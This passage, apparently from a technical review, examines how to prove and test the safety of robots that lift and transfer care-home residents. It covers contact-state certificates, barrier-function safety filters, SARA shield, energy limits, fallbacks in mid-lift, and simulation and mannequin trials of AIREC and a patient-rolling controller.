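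A drone in flight obeys one set of equations, but the equations for a resident held just above a seat change when she touches it. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single smooth certificate often stops being valid when a contact begins, ends or starts to slide, so engineers may need a separate certificate for each combination of contact states. Suppose the resident can touch the robot and the furniture in ten places, and at each place she can be apart from the surface, sticking to it or sliding along it. That gives $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations. Most will never happen, but the proof has to rule them out.

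The timing of each contact is also uncertain. If the height of the seat cushion varies by 2 cm and the robot lowers her at 5 cm per second, she could land at any point in a 0.4-second period. The controller issues 12 commands in that time, and the tool has to follow both possibilities, contact and no contact, through all of them.

Then there is the resident herself. Her muscles may be slack during one lift and rigid during the next, so the model needs a range for her stiffness as well as her weight. Allowing her to push is expensive too. The earlier tilt limit of almost 17 degrees assumed that she lies still. If she may also push with 100 newtons down the slope, she stays put only while

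$$W\sin\theta + 100 \le 0.3\,W\cos\theta$$

where $W$ is her weight, about 490 newtons, and $\theta$ is the tilt. The largest safe tilt falls to about 5 degrees. A controller that works well with a mannequin might fail this proof, and the failure would be informative, because residents do push.

Cameras add a different problem because nobody can write down the set of all images of a resident in bed. One VNN-COMP problem concerns cameras on indoor robots and covers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 cases. But a camera on a robot moving at 10 cm per second travels more than 3 mm between commands, several hundred times as far. Some researchers train a second network to generate images from a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and verify the controller on every image that network can produce. Such a proof covers only the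 generated images, which may not include a blanket over the resident's legs.

The practical solution is to leave the camera out of the proof. The engineers assume that the vision system locates each of the five points on her body to within, say, 2 cm, and prove the property for every error up to that size. They then need test data to support the assumption, including data from lifts in which the robot's own arms hide part of her from view.

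It may also be possible to prove something about the carry, the stage of the transfer when the main contacts should stay the same. If the engineers treat the resident as one rigid body lying on two forearms, she has 12 state variables, as many as the quadrotor: three coordinates of position, three angles and a speed for each. They would then have to bound everything this model leaves out, such as her head rolling, her knees bending and the arms lagging behind their commands. If those bounds are small enough, proving that she stays on the arms for a few seconds looks feasible. The proof would not cover the approach or the lowering, when most of the contacts change.

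### What robustness to small errors proves

Most of the image problems in VNN-COMP concern local robustness, the property that a small change to a given input does not change the answer. For a controller, this means

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x_0)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x - x_0\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is a particular reading, $\varepsilon$ is the largest sensor error and $\delta$ is the largest permitted change in the command. This is worth having. Networks can react violently to changes too small for a person to notice, and a robot holding someone should not jerk because its estimate of her shoulder position flickered by a few millimetres.

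But robustness doesn't mean the original command was right. A network that tells the robot to open its arms mid-lift, whatever its sensors read, is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only readings close to the chosen ones. If those come from recordings of successful lifts, the proof doesn't cover a posture that never occurred in them.

The medical significance of $\delta$ depends on the part of the body the robot is touching. Suppose the proof limits the change in the forearm's commanded position to 1 cm. With the illustrative stiffnesses used earlier, a 1 cm change alters the force by about 17 newtons on soft tissue and 67 newtons on ribs. Small errors can also build up. If every command were wrong by 0.01 degrees in the same direction and nothing corrected the error, a joint would be 18 degrees off after 1,800 commands. Feedback would normally correct most of this error, but only an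 analysis of the closed loop can show that it does.

Too much robustness could even be dangerous. If the resident slips by 2 cm, the readings may look exactly like a sensor error of 2 cm. A network that provably ignores such errors would also ignore the slip. The engineers could improve the sensors so that $\varepsilon$ is smaller than any slip that matters, or add slip sensors to the arms to distinguish the two cases.

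### Controllers with explicit limits

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by not using a learned controller. A model-based controller calculates each command from equations. Many times a second it solves a problem of the form

$$\min_u J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u), \quad N_i \le N_{\max,i}, \quad |T_i| \le \mu N_i$$

$u$ is the command, $J$ is an objective that decreases as the movement gets closer to the plan, and $g$ is the model of the robot and the person. At each contact $i$, $N_i$ is the force pressing on her, $N_{\max,i}$ is its limit, $T_i$ is the sideways force and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The last condition keeps her from sliding. An inspector can read the force limit for her back, and a clinician can change it without retraining.

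The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes two ways to handle competing aims. Some controllers rank them strictly, so that balance, contact and motor limits always come before posture. Others combine the aims in a weighted sum, which allows smoother compromises between comfort and speed but lets a large enough gain in one outweigh a loss in the other. Cardona and colleagues therefore recommend making critical safety requirements hard constraints, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh.

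Helping someone stand up from a chair is a standard task for these controllers. The resident in the example cannot stand, but suppose a neighbour of the same weight can normally support 60% of it with her legs. The robot has to supply the other 196 newtons, and the engineers set a limit of 250. If her knees give way, holding her up takes about 490 newtons, so the controller must either exceed the limit or let her sink. With an explicit model, the engineers can find this conflict before anyone uses the robot and decide what should happen, such as lowering her back onto the chair. A learned controller faces the same conflict, but its response comes from training and is hard to find by inspecting the controller.

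The weakness of the model-based controller is $g$. To roll someone onto her side in bed, the controller needs estimates of where her centre of mass is, how her hips and spine bend and how firmly the mattress grips her. If the model puts her centre of mass 5 cm from its true position, the calculated moment could be wrong by about 25 newton-metres. The controller would then satisfy every constraint in its calculations while the real forces exceeded the limits. Force sensors can correct some of this during the movement. Cardona and colleagues argue that the models have to adapt to each person, and that the controller also needs an estimate of what the person is trying to do and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

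A learned controller reacts to what it senses, but it can still depend on a body model. AIREC's network learned about bodies only from the jointed figure in the simulator, and nobody can inspect the resulting model in the finished network. Training on figures of many shapes and weights makes a learned controller more tolerant of variety than a calculation based on one set of measurements, but a proof about either kind needs an explicit body model.

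The two approaches can be combined. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a model-based controller designed to tolerate errors in its commands up to a set size. A network learns to imitate this controller. If the network's error provably stays below that size, the original safety and stability guarantees carry over, though they become probabilistic when disturbances are random. Running the network can be much faster than solving the equations each time, which matters for a robot with 35 controlled movements. For a transfer, the engineers would first have to write a model-based controller that can lift this resident safely despite the errors in its model of her body.

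## Adding a separate safety layer

Engineers who cannot prove that a network is safe can instead prove something about a smaller system that can overrule it. This safety layer sits between the network and the motors. The network can then be as large and as hard to inspect as AIREC's, because the guarantee depends on the layer detecting danger in time and having a safe alternative, rather than on the network being right.

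### Monitor, decision rule and fallback

A safety layer has three parts. The monitor checks measurements against limits, such as a 10-degree limit on the tilt of the resident's trunk. The decision rule determines whether to pass, change or block each command. The fallback is what the robot does when no version of the command is acceptable. One common design merges the monitor and the decision rule into a safety filter, which Zanella and colleagues define as a layer that takes a command designed only for the task and returns the closest command that satisfies the safety constraints.

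The safety layer should have its own sensors and computer. If it shares a camera with the network and that camera gives the wrong position for the person's shoulder, both will be wrong at the same time. Separation also lets the maker retrain the network without repeating the safety proof, although a worse network will trigger the layer more often.

### Filtering commands with a barrier function

Most safety filters use a barrier function $h$, which measures the distance left before a limit. At every step the filter solves

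$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{net}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

where $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command, $x_t$ is the current state and $x_{t+1}$ is the state that a model predicts will follow from $u$. The constraint is the barrier condition used earlier to certify a controller, but here software enforces it while the robot runs. In the earlier example, where a tilt of 8 degrees may grow by at most 0.2, a command that would add 0.1 passes unchanged and one that would add 0.5 shrinks to 0.2. At 9.5 degrees, the allowance is 0.05.

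This is much easier than proving the network safe. Reachability analysis has to bound every state that could arise over 1,800 commands, whereas the filter looks one step ahead from the state the robot is in. What remains to prove is that an acceptable command always exists, which is not obvious. Suppose her trunk is tilting outwards at 10 degrees per second and the arms can slow this by at most 25 degrees per second each second. She will tilt another 2 degrees before the movement stops, so a filter that first reacts at 9 degrees is too late. The barrier has to include the stopping distance:

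$$h = 10 - |\theta| - \frac{\omega^2}{2a}$$

where $\theta$ is the tilt, $\omega$ is its outward speed and $a$ is the greatest deceleration. Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, likewise combine position and speed in one barrier, and prove that a robot arm's joints stay within their limits. However, they treat the motors' torque limits as soft constraints, which the software may exceed at a penalty. A real motor can't exceed its maximum torque. For a robot lifting near the limit of its shoulders, the command that would keep the resident safe may be one the motors cannot carry out.

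The robot also follows commands imperfectly. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with this by placing the barrier inside the physical limit and allowing for the low-level controller's tracking error. If the arms can be a degree off, the filter should use a limit of 9 degrees instead of 10.

Forces are harder to filter than positions because the force in a barrier such as $h = F_{\max} - F$ depends on whether the arm is touching her, where it is touching her, and how stiff she is at that point. Zhang and colleagues add that a command often affects such quantities only after a delay, which makes provable filters difficult to construct. Most filters are also designed to prevent or soften contact. According to *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026), no earlier work had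 built safety measures into barrier functions for tasks that rely on continuous contact, such as rehabilitation. The paper separates strict safety constraints from less important aims, which it ranks.

Ranking doesn't settle a conflict between two strict constraints, such as the force limit and holding up the neighbour whose knees gave way.

### How SARA shield checks each movement

SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis), a framework by Thumm and colleagues, is one of the most complete safety layers for robots that may touch people. It limits the robot's energy and works with any controller, including a learned one.

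The shield first calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the robot stops. It allows for error in the measured position of each body part and assumes that the part could move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, a figure from a machinery standard. If the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could move up to 48 cm in that time, in addition to the measurement error. The shield represents these regions, and those the robot's links could occupy, as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.

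The shield then adds a complete braking manoeuvre to one short step of the robot's intended movement and tests the combination. On the arm that Thumm and colleagues used, this happened about 167 times a second. If the combination passes, the robot takes the step; otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed in the previous cycle. A robot that starts from a standstill therefore always has a tested way to stop. The proof is by induction and requires that a stopped robot be safe for as long as it stays stopped.

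Where the robot and the person could touch, the shield checks whether the contact could clamp the person. Clamping can occur between the robot and a fixed object, such as a table, or between two parts of the robot. The shield rules it out if the gap is wider than the body part or if every point on the robot link is moving away from the other surface. For the size of each body part, it uses measurements that 95% of people don't exceed. It also has to account for combinations of body parts, because two stacked hands can be trapped in a gap that is too wide to trap one.

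Finally, the shield slows the robot until the energy of the link is below a limit for that body part, shape and type of contact. The table gives some of these limits in joules.

| Body part | Blunt surface, clamped or free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
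| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The limits for blunt contact come from the industrial robot standard, so they share the weaknesses of its pain data. Most of the limits for edges come from experiments on substitute tissue, and using them assumes that human skin behaves like an animal's dew claw.

The benefit is speed. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated the robot moving among them. With SARA shield the robot completed about 93% of the movement it would have made with no shield, compared with 59% for a method that stops before any contact. Without the distinction between clamped and free contact, the figure was 82%. (Oddly, the distinction also helped with a blunt tool, for which the two listed limits are the same.)

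Two experiments tested the energy limits on a real arm. In the first, the robot pressed a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. None of the 100 measurements, which covered five body parts and four tool shapes, exceeded the force limit. In the second, the robot struck a pendulum, and a motion-tracking system measured how high it swung. The energy follows from the height:

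$$E = m g\,\Delta z$$

where $m$ is the pendulum's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta z$ is the rise of its centre of mass. A collision that gives 0.7 joules to a 4.1 kg pendulum lifts it by about 1.7 cm. The team set five energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules and used pendulums from 1.1 to 6.1 kg. In about 145 collisions, the pendulum's energy never exceeded the limit.

The pendulum test would have exposed a large error in the energy calculation but could have missed a small one, because the pendulum receives all of the robot's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the two masses match. The robot's effective mass was 4.3 kg, so the lightest pendulum would have received only about two thirds of the energy even in a perfectly elastic collision. At higher speeds, the measured energy was well below the limit. Thumm and colleagues suggest this may be because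 the collisions were not elastic.

Several of the shield's assumptions fail when the robot transfers the resident. The shield assumes that a person does not actively move into a harmful contact, but a resident having a spasm might. It treats objects that could trap someone as immovable, but a wheelchair can roll. Once the robot's arms are around her, she is between two robot links for the rest of the lift, so every contact counts as clamped. Thumm and colleagues also limit only the brief force at the start of a contact. They leave sustained forces to a separate system, which in their experiments was a force sensor that triggered a reaction within a tenth of a second.

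The shield would be more useful as the arms approach the bed before the lift, and for protecting the carer, who touches the robot only briefly. But protecting the carer could endanger the resident. If the carer reaches towards a moving arm during the carry, the shield may stop the robot and leave the resident hanging.

### An energy filter and a machine-checked monitor

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a small robot arm to pick objects such as screws from a person's open palm. Unlike AIREC's reward, theirs included the contact force. A controller that they rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding a reward for low force cut this to 13%, and further terms for smoothness and for slowing near the hand cut it to 0.2%. Training made excessive force rare but did not rule it out, so they added a filter with the barrier

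$$h = E_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2} m \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the velocity of the gripper, $m$ is 0.93 kg and $E_{\max}$ is 0.30 joules. In practice the filter is a speed limit. If the network commands more than about 0.80 metres per second, the filter keeps the direction and reduces the speed.

Twelve healthy people took part in 360 handovers, and the force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in all of them. That is a good result for this task, but the proof shows only that the commanded speed stays within the energy limit, provided that the arm follows its commands and the assumed mass is right. The assumed mass of 0.93 kg seems low for an arm and gripper together. If the effective mass were 4 kg, close to that of the arm that Thumm and colleagues tested, the kinetic energy at the same top speed would be about 1.3 joules.

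Mulkana and colleagues then infer that the energy limit keeps the force below 50 newtons, but this doesn't follow without a limit on stiffness. For a clamped hand, 0.30 joules produces a peak of 50 newtons only if the contact stiffness is about 4 newtons per millimetre. The factory limits for a hand imply a stiffness closer to 80, at which the peak would be about 220 newtons. The low forces in the trials were therefore probably due more to the trained controller's gentle approach, and to hands that were free to move, than to the filter's guarantee.

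In a separate test of 30 reaching movements on the real arm, only half ended within 1 cm of the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the simulator and the robot, and partly to the filter suppressing small corrections near the target. A transfer robot needs such corrections when lowering someone between two armrests.

Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, proves something about the decision rule itself. LeanSafeHRC is a monitor written in Lean, a language in which the same code can run as a program and serve as the subject of a computer-checked proof. This removes the risk that programmers introduce a mistake when they translate a proved design into software. The monitor takes in the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It assigns one of four risk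 levels and looks up the response:

- Safe: continue.
- Warning: reduce speed.
- Danger: make a protective stop.
- Emergency: make an emergency stop.

Rashid proves three main theorems. The monitor always selects an action that its policy permits for the current risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the level is "safe". It always selects the mildest permitted action, with an emergency stop ranked as the most severe. The proofs hold for every possible combination of readings and thresholds, but Rashid has so far run the monitor only on seven written scenarios, not on a robot.

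The monitor's decision rule can be correct and still be unsuitable for transfers. The monitor classes a very short distance between person and robot as dangerous, and during a transfer that distance is zero. With ordinary thresholds, it would order a protective stop as soon as the robot touched the resident, and all three theorems would still be true. Engineers could replace "stop" with "lower her onto the bed" and prove similar theorems about the new policy without much difficulty, but showing that lowering her is safe would be hard.

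| System | What the proof shows | What the proof assumes | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA shield | Each robot link that could touch a person stays below the energy limit for that contact | The energy limits are right, tracking errors are bounded, people move at no more than 1.6 m/s and not into harm, and a stopped robot is safe | 100 force measurements and about 145 pendulum collisions, all within limits |
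| ContactRL's filter | The commanded speed keeps the energy at or below 0.30 J | The mass is right and the arm follows its commands. The force limit needs a further assumption about stiffness | 360 handovers, all below 10 N |
| LeanSafeHRC | The monitor selects the mildest action that its policy permits | The readings, thresholds and policy are right, and the robot carries out the action | None |

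### Collision energy and holding force

SARA shield and ContactRL both limit kinetic energy because it determines how hard a moving robot can hit someone. Zanella and colleagues set out the calculation behind the factory standard. When a robot hits a body part that cannot move away, the tissue compresses like a spring until it has absorbed all the energy. A spring of stiffness $k$ under a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so

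$$\frac{F^2}{2k} = \frac{1}{2}mv^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

A robot forearm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 0.25 metres per second, a speed that the standard's reduced-speed mode treats as safe, has 0.31 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a body part that cannot recoil and has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, roughly what the factory limits imply for the chest, the force peaks at about 125 newtons. The peak is lower if the body part can recoil. With the same stiffness, a person's free forearm, which the standard gives an effective mass of 2 kg, would take about 51 newtons.

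The calculation works for a collision but not for a hold. A motionless arm that supports half of a 50 kg resident has no kinetic energy but presses on her with 245 newtons. An energy filter would register zero and let the arm keep pressing indefinitely. It would do the same if the arm rested on a narrow ridge, or if the motors were slowly crushing her against the other arm. Zanella and colleagues point out that safety also requires limiting power, the rate at which a robot delivers energy, but a motionless arm delivers no power either.

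A limit on stored energy comes closer to what a lift requires. Many robot controllers make an arm behave like a spring stretched between its commanded and actual positions. A spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre has to stretch about 2.5 cm to hold up 245 newtons, which stores 3 joules. Zanella and colleagues describe a controller that limits both this stored energy and kinetic energy to control the force that remains after an impact. This bounds the force, but the limit has to be chosen for lifting. With the chest's collision limit of 1.6 joules, the spring could supply only about 180 newtons, and the arm would sink under her.

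Another method, the energy tank, gives the controller a fixed energy budget and cuts off its commands when the budget runs out. A budget of 1.6 joules would lift a 50 kg resident by about 3 millimetres. Engineers could exempt the energy needed to support her weight, but then the tank would not limit the force that presses on her back.

A newer filter allows faster movement but does not solve the basic problem. In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) limit only the energy of movement towards an expected contact. At the same energy limit, their robot arm reached about four times the peak speed allowed by a limit on total energy. The filter could help an arm withdraw quickly from the resident, but it would not protect her skin as the arm slides beneath her, because that movement runs along her back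 instead of into it.

The layer therefore also has to use touch sensors to enforce the earlier limits on force, pressure and holding time. Miller and colleagues regard whole-body touch sensing as essential for future versions of AIREC. Until that sensing matures, they suggest control that limits the robot's force and lets its body yield. But the yielding must also have a limit, or the robot will give way under her weight.

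### Why a stop is not a safe fallback in mid-lift

Stopping a factory arm usually ends the danger, but stopping a care robot in mid-lift leaves the resident hanging with no plan for getting her down. AIREC's own safety stops, which respond to poor balance and to excessive torque or position error, would create the same problem during a lift.

The stop itself can hurt her. If the arms are lowering her at 0.25 metres per second and halt in a twentieth of a second, the force under an arm that carries half her weight rises from 245 to about 370 newtons, which exceeds the illustrative 300-newton limit used earlier. Halting over half a second raises the force only to about 258 newtons, but the arms travel another 6 cm, so the safety layer has to start the stop earlier.

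If she is already falling, a stop does nothing for her. A freely slipping body falls

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

which is about 20 cm in 200 milliseconds. In that time AIREC's network issues six commands, and she reaches a speed of about 2 metres per second. Even if the arms could get underneath her, catching her within a further 10 cm would take an average force of about 1,450 newtons, three times her weight.

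Most slips start more slowly. If she lies on arms that tilt by 20 degrees and the friction coefficient is 0.3, she slides only about 1 cm in the first 200 milliseconds. A slip sensor could detect that in time for the robot to level its arms. Because no fallback will work once she is falling freely, the layer should respond to shrinking margins, such as a growing tilt or the first centimetre of movement.

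SARA shield's method could still apply with a different end state. The layer would check each movement together with a complete route to a surface that can support her, instead of with a stop. The robot would make the next movement only if it could still lower her onto such a surface afterwards.

That makes the fallback much harder to prove safe. A return to the bed might take 10 seconds, or 300 commands at AIREC's rate, and it ends with her body touching the mattress. But the fallback can be simpler than the network. It can keep the same grip, follow one slow path and aim for a wide, soft surface without armrests. The rigid-body proof that looked feasible for a few seconds of carrying would suit this movement better than it suits the network. Adding a safety layer therefore reduces the amount of movement the engineers have to prove safe, but they would still have to model the resident, which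 is the hardest part of the model.

### Holding, lowering, returning or handing over

| Fallback | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold her still | The grip is sound and a carer is close | The grip is already slipping, or nobody comes in time |
| Lower her straight down | The bed or the seat is directly underneath | She is over the floor, or the wheelchair has moved |
| Return her to the bed | Early in the carry, with both arms working | A motor or sensor has failed, or someone has put something on the bed |
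| Hand over to a carer | A carer is present with a hoist or another way to take the weight | The carer is alone and tries to lift her by hand |

Holding is the easiest to carry out and gives people time to think. It works only for a few minutes, because pressure on her skin continues and a motor working above its rated torque will overheat unless a brake takes the load. She may also be frightened, and the grip may fail if she struggles.

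Lowering the patient is best at the start and end of the transfer. Lowering her from 30 cm above the mattress at 5 cm per second takes six seconds. Midway through the turn, there may be only floor beneath her. A human carer would lower a falling patient to the floor, but AIREC is badly suited to this. Miller and colleagues found that even reaching down to a standard wheelchair seat 45 cm high forced a compromise between a secure grip and balance.

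During the first half of the carry, returning to the bed is usually better than continuing to the wheelchair, because the mattress is larger and cannot roll away. The safety layer has to keep checking that the bed is clear. It also needs a rule for when the wheelchair becomes the closer safe place, and the rule should prevent the robot from switching back and forth between the two.

Handing over to a carer has the longest history. *Development of a nursing care assistant robot RIBA* describes how the carer gave the robot instructions by touching its arms, a method its designers called tactile guidance. A carer could use the same method to guide a stalled robot in lowering the resident onto the bed. The carer would take over the decisions while the robot still held the resident's weight. One person should not take 50 kg from a robot's arms, so a handover plan that relies on this would shift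 the risk of injury from the resident to the carer.

The right fallback depends on the fault. If the network issues a strange command but the robot otherwise works, a simple controller can take her back to the bed. If a shoulder motor fails, its brake should hold while a carer brings a hoist, because the other arm alone might not be able to support her. If the tracking camera fails, the robot could lower her slowly using touch and force sensors. The layer has to diagnose the fault well enough to avoid choosing a fallback that needs the broken part.

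Designers can make all four options safer before the lift starts. They can plan for the wheelchair to be close to the bed and for the robot to carry her as low as the furniture allows, with little time over bare floor. None of this requires a proof, and a lower carry reduces the harm from any fall that the layer fails to prevent.

### Slings, brakes and joints that yield

Mechanical protection still works when the software is wrong. RIBA had a soft exterior of urethane foam, according to RIKEN (2009), and such padding spreads pressure whatever the controller does. The closest equivalent for a drop is a sling beneath the resident, attached to an overhead track and kept just slack enough for the robot's arms to work.

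Slack in the straps increases the force of the catch. If she falls 5 cm before the straps tighten and they then stretch by 5 cm, the average force during the catch is about 980 newtons, twice her weight. A motor that takes up the slack as she moves would reduce that force. The sling would also let a carer take over without lifting her. But staff would have to fit it correctly, and it would carry the same risks as any hoist sling. Once it is in place, a care home might reasonably ask why the hoist should not do the lifting.

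Spring-loaded brakes engage when the power fails. They can hold the robot's arms in place without software and without overheating the motors. However, a brake keeps an arm in position even if the arm is crushing someone, so a carer needs a way to release the brake gradually.

A load-limiting joint contains a clutch that slips above a set torque. Each shoulder in the example needs about 250 newton-metres to hold its share of the resident and its own arm. A clutch set at 300 newton-metres would let the arm, half a metre from the shoulder, press on her with about 100 newtons more than her weight requires. The abrupt stop described above would raise the torque to about 375 newton-metres, so the clutch would slip and she would fall. A higher setting would prevent the fall but allow more crushing force.

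The clutch responds the same way to supporting her and pressing up into her back, because both load the joint in the same direction. But a forearm that lies across her chest can yield upwards without letting her drop. The designers could therefore put low-force clutches in any arm that only steadies her from above, and rely on brakes, padding and a backup sling for the arms that carry her weight.

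## Testing in simulation and on mannequins

Every protection described so far, from the barrier on tilt to the clutch in the shoulder, depends on measurements such as the friction between a nightdress and a forearm. Simulated bodies and mannequins let engineers make some of these measurements, and watch the controller fail, without hurting anyone. The two studies closest to the resident's transfer, both from November 2026, are the work on AIREC and a study of a controller trained to roll an injured person over.

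### AIREC in simulation

Miller and colleagues trained AIREC's controller on a jointed figure 155 cm tall, whose weight varied between 11 and 33 kg across attempts. They also varied the starting positions of the robot and the figure, the bend of the figure's joints and the exact goal. To guide training, they drew a rough curve of 100 waypoints for the body to follow, and counted a waypoint as reached if the body came within 25 cm of it. The controller first learned to follow the whole curve, then gradually left it for movements that scored better. Engineers did not specify the final path, so they have to run the controller to find out what it is.

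For comparison, they trained simpler baseline controllers, five for each of two routes. On the longer route, only one succeeded. One turned the figure through a full circle, and the others threw it or carried it by the ankles. On the shorter route, the baselines typically threw the figure, dropped it into the robot's other hand, or lifted it by one thigh or by the head. With the full reward, all ten training runs carried it in much the same way. That consistency is useful to a tester because training involves chance, so two runs with the same reward can produce different controllers. A maker that retrains a controller therefore can't assume that the old test results still apply.

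Training also exposed loopholes in the reward. When the robot earned points for every moment the figure was close to its target position, it rushed to the wheelchair to collect points for longer and placed the figure less precisely. Miller and colleagues fixed this by rewarding progress instead. They also added a condition to stop the robot earning points by pushing the figure aside as it withdrew. These loopholes were easy to spot on screen, but one that led the robot to press too hard on the ribs would not be, because the simulated figure would look the same.

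The controller carried the figure along much the same path in 1,000 simulated transfers across the weight range, though slightly higher when the figure was light. Separate training covered heights from 115 to 180 cm. The shortest figure started with its feet resting on the robot's hand, and the tallest barely fitted the compact Japanese wheelchair. Miller and colleagues report that the robot still completed the transfer "in most cases", but give no percentage.

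The resident weighs 50 kg, more than any of these bodies. An adult 155 cm tall who weighed 33 kg would be dangerously thin. The range reflects what the real robot can carry. Training at 50 kg with stronger simulated motors would be easy, but it would produce a new controller that needed all the same tests again.

The most demanding simulated test imitated sudden movements by the patient. At each time step, the simulation had a one in ten chance of pushing the figure's chest with a force of 300 to 500 newtons. If each push lasted for one command, a thirtieth of a second, there would be about three pushes per second, and a 400-newton push would change the speed of a 33 kg body by about 0.4 metres per second. Controllers trained with these pushes learned to hold the figure more tightly, with the left hand wrapped over its left shoulder and the right hand closer to its chest.

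That hold should make a drop less likely. But the reward has no term for force on the body, so the robot may have learned to hold securely by squeezing. The pushes are also a poor imitation of a spasm, because a spasm bends or straightens the patient's own joints and can last for seconds. Engineers could simulate one by making the figure's hips and knees stiffen for a second or two at random moments during the lift.

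### What the physical robot did

Miller and colleagues recorded successful transfers in the simulator and sent the same positions to the motors of the real AIREC. This is called open-loop replay, in which the controller doesn't react to what happens during the movement. The network that had learned to cope with pushes and different bodies therefore did not control the real robot.

They also slowed the recording from 30 commands a second to 10. The robot's built-in motor controller does not follow the simple law used in the simulator, and the mismatch grew with speed. Slowing a movement to a third of its speed cuts the forces from starting, turning and braking to a ninth, while the weight stays the same. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the hardware test left out much of the physics that the simulator was most likely to have wrong.

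In a replica bedroom, AIREC lifted a 15 kg plastic mannequin from the bed, turned through 90 degrees, lowered it into a wheelchair and withdrew. It did this for each of two wheelchair positions. The mannequin wore jeans and a jumper, and the team had loosely tied its wrists together and its knees together to keep the limbs from flopping. As far as Miller and colleagues know, no humanoid had done such a transfer before without a person helping.

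Replaying the same recording did not always work. The researchers report both failures and successes, but they give neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so readers cannot estimate the failure rate. Since the commands were identical each time, the differences in outcome must have come from something else, such as how the mannequin lay, how its clothes gripped, or how closely the motors followed the commands. A controller that reacted to these differences might have corrected for them or made them worse.

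AIREC's own safety stops also caused trouble. One halts the robot if its balance point leaves a 12 cm square. The team added this rule to the simulator with a heavy penalty, so the controller learned to keep the point inside the square. Other stops halt the robot when a joint's torque or position error is too large. These happened often while the robot lowered the mannequin into the wheelchair, and the team could not eliminate them. Several joints were already close to their limits with a load less than a third of the resident's weight. A stop during a mannequin test only spoils the attempt, but if one happened while the robot was handling the resident, the fallback would have to take over.

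| | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Reacts 30 times a second | Replays a recording at a third of the speed |
| Body | 11 to 33 kg; in separate training, 115 to 180 cm | One mannequin, 15 kg and 155 cm, with wrists and knees tied |
| Disturbances | Pushes of 300 to 500 N on the chest | None reported |
| Wheelchair | Fixed to the floor | A standard wheelchair that could tip |
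| Force on the body | None reported | None reported; torque sensors in the arm joints only |
| Outcome | Completed in most cases, no rate given for the varied heights | Successes and failures, no rate given |

Neither column covers a controller reacting to a physical body, as the robot would have to do with the resident. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the demonstration as evidence that the movement is physically possible, not as a validation of the controller. They name two barriers to trials with people. The shoulder motors are weak, which they consider an engineering problem, and the network has no safety certificate, which they consider more fundamental.

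### Rolling a simulated patient

Unlike the AIREC work, the rolling study measured how the movement affects the patient's spine. A medic who finds an injured person lying face down has to turn them over without twisting a back that may be broken. The standard technique is the log roll, in which the shoulders and hips turn together. Carers also roll people to fit a hoist sling, so the task matters in care homes too.

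Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on simulated bodies and tested it on five other simulated bodies. The paper calls these five "real human models", meaning computer models scaled to the measurements of real people. The tests involved no people or physical robots. The simulation didn't include a robot either, and the software applied forces directly to two points on the body, up to 300 newtons horizontally and 200 vertically. A real robot would also have to reach those points, keep its grip and avoid falling over.

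The medical literature gives no safe amount of spinal movement for such a patient, so Williams and colleagues chose a limit of 10 degrees in each direction. During training, the reward subtracted a penalty proportional to

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{\theta_i^2}{m_i^2}$$

where $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ are the angles by which the spine bends forwards or backwards, bends sideways and twists, and $m_i$ is the end of the normal range for each movement. Dividing by the range makes the same angle cost more where the spine has less room. Ten degrees of forward bending, out of 77, adds about 0.02, while ten degrees of twist, out of 46, adds about 0.05.

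They ran each controller 100 times on each of the five bodies.

| Controller | Rolls completed | Completed within the safety limits | Peak twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied bodies | 85.3% | 70.2% | 11.7° |
| Trained on one body | 81.3% | 63.7% | 9.4° |
| Random choice of contact points | 51.5% | 4.0% | 18.6° |
| Constant strong push | 79.7% | 0% | 27.4° |
| Constant medium push | 3.0% | 0% | 2.1° |

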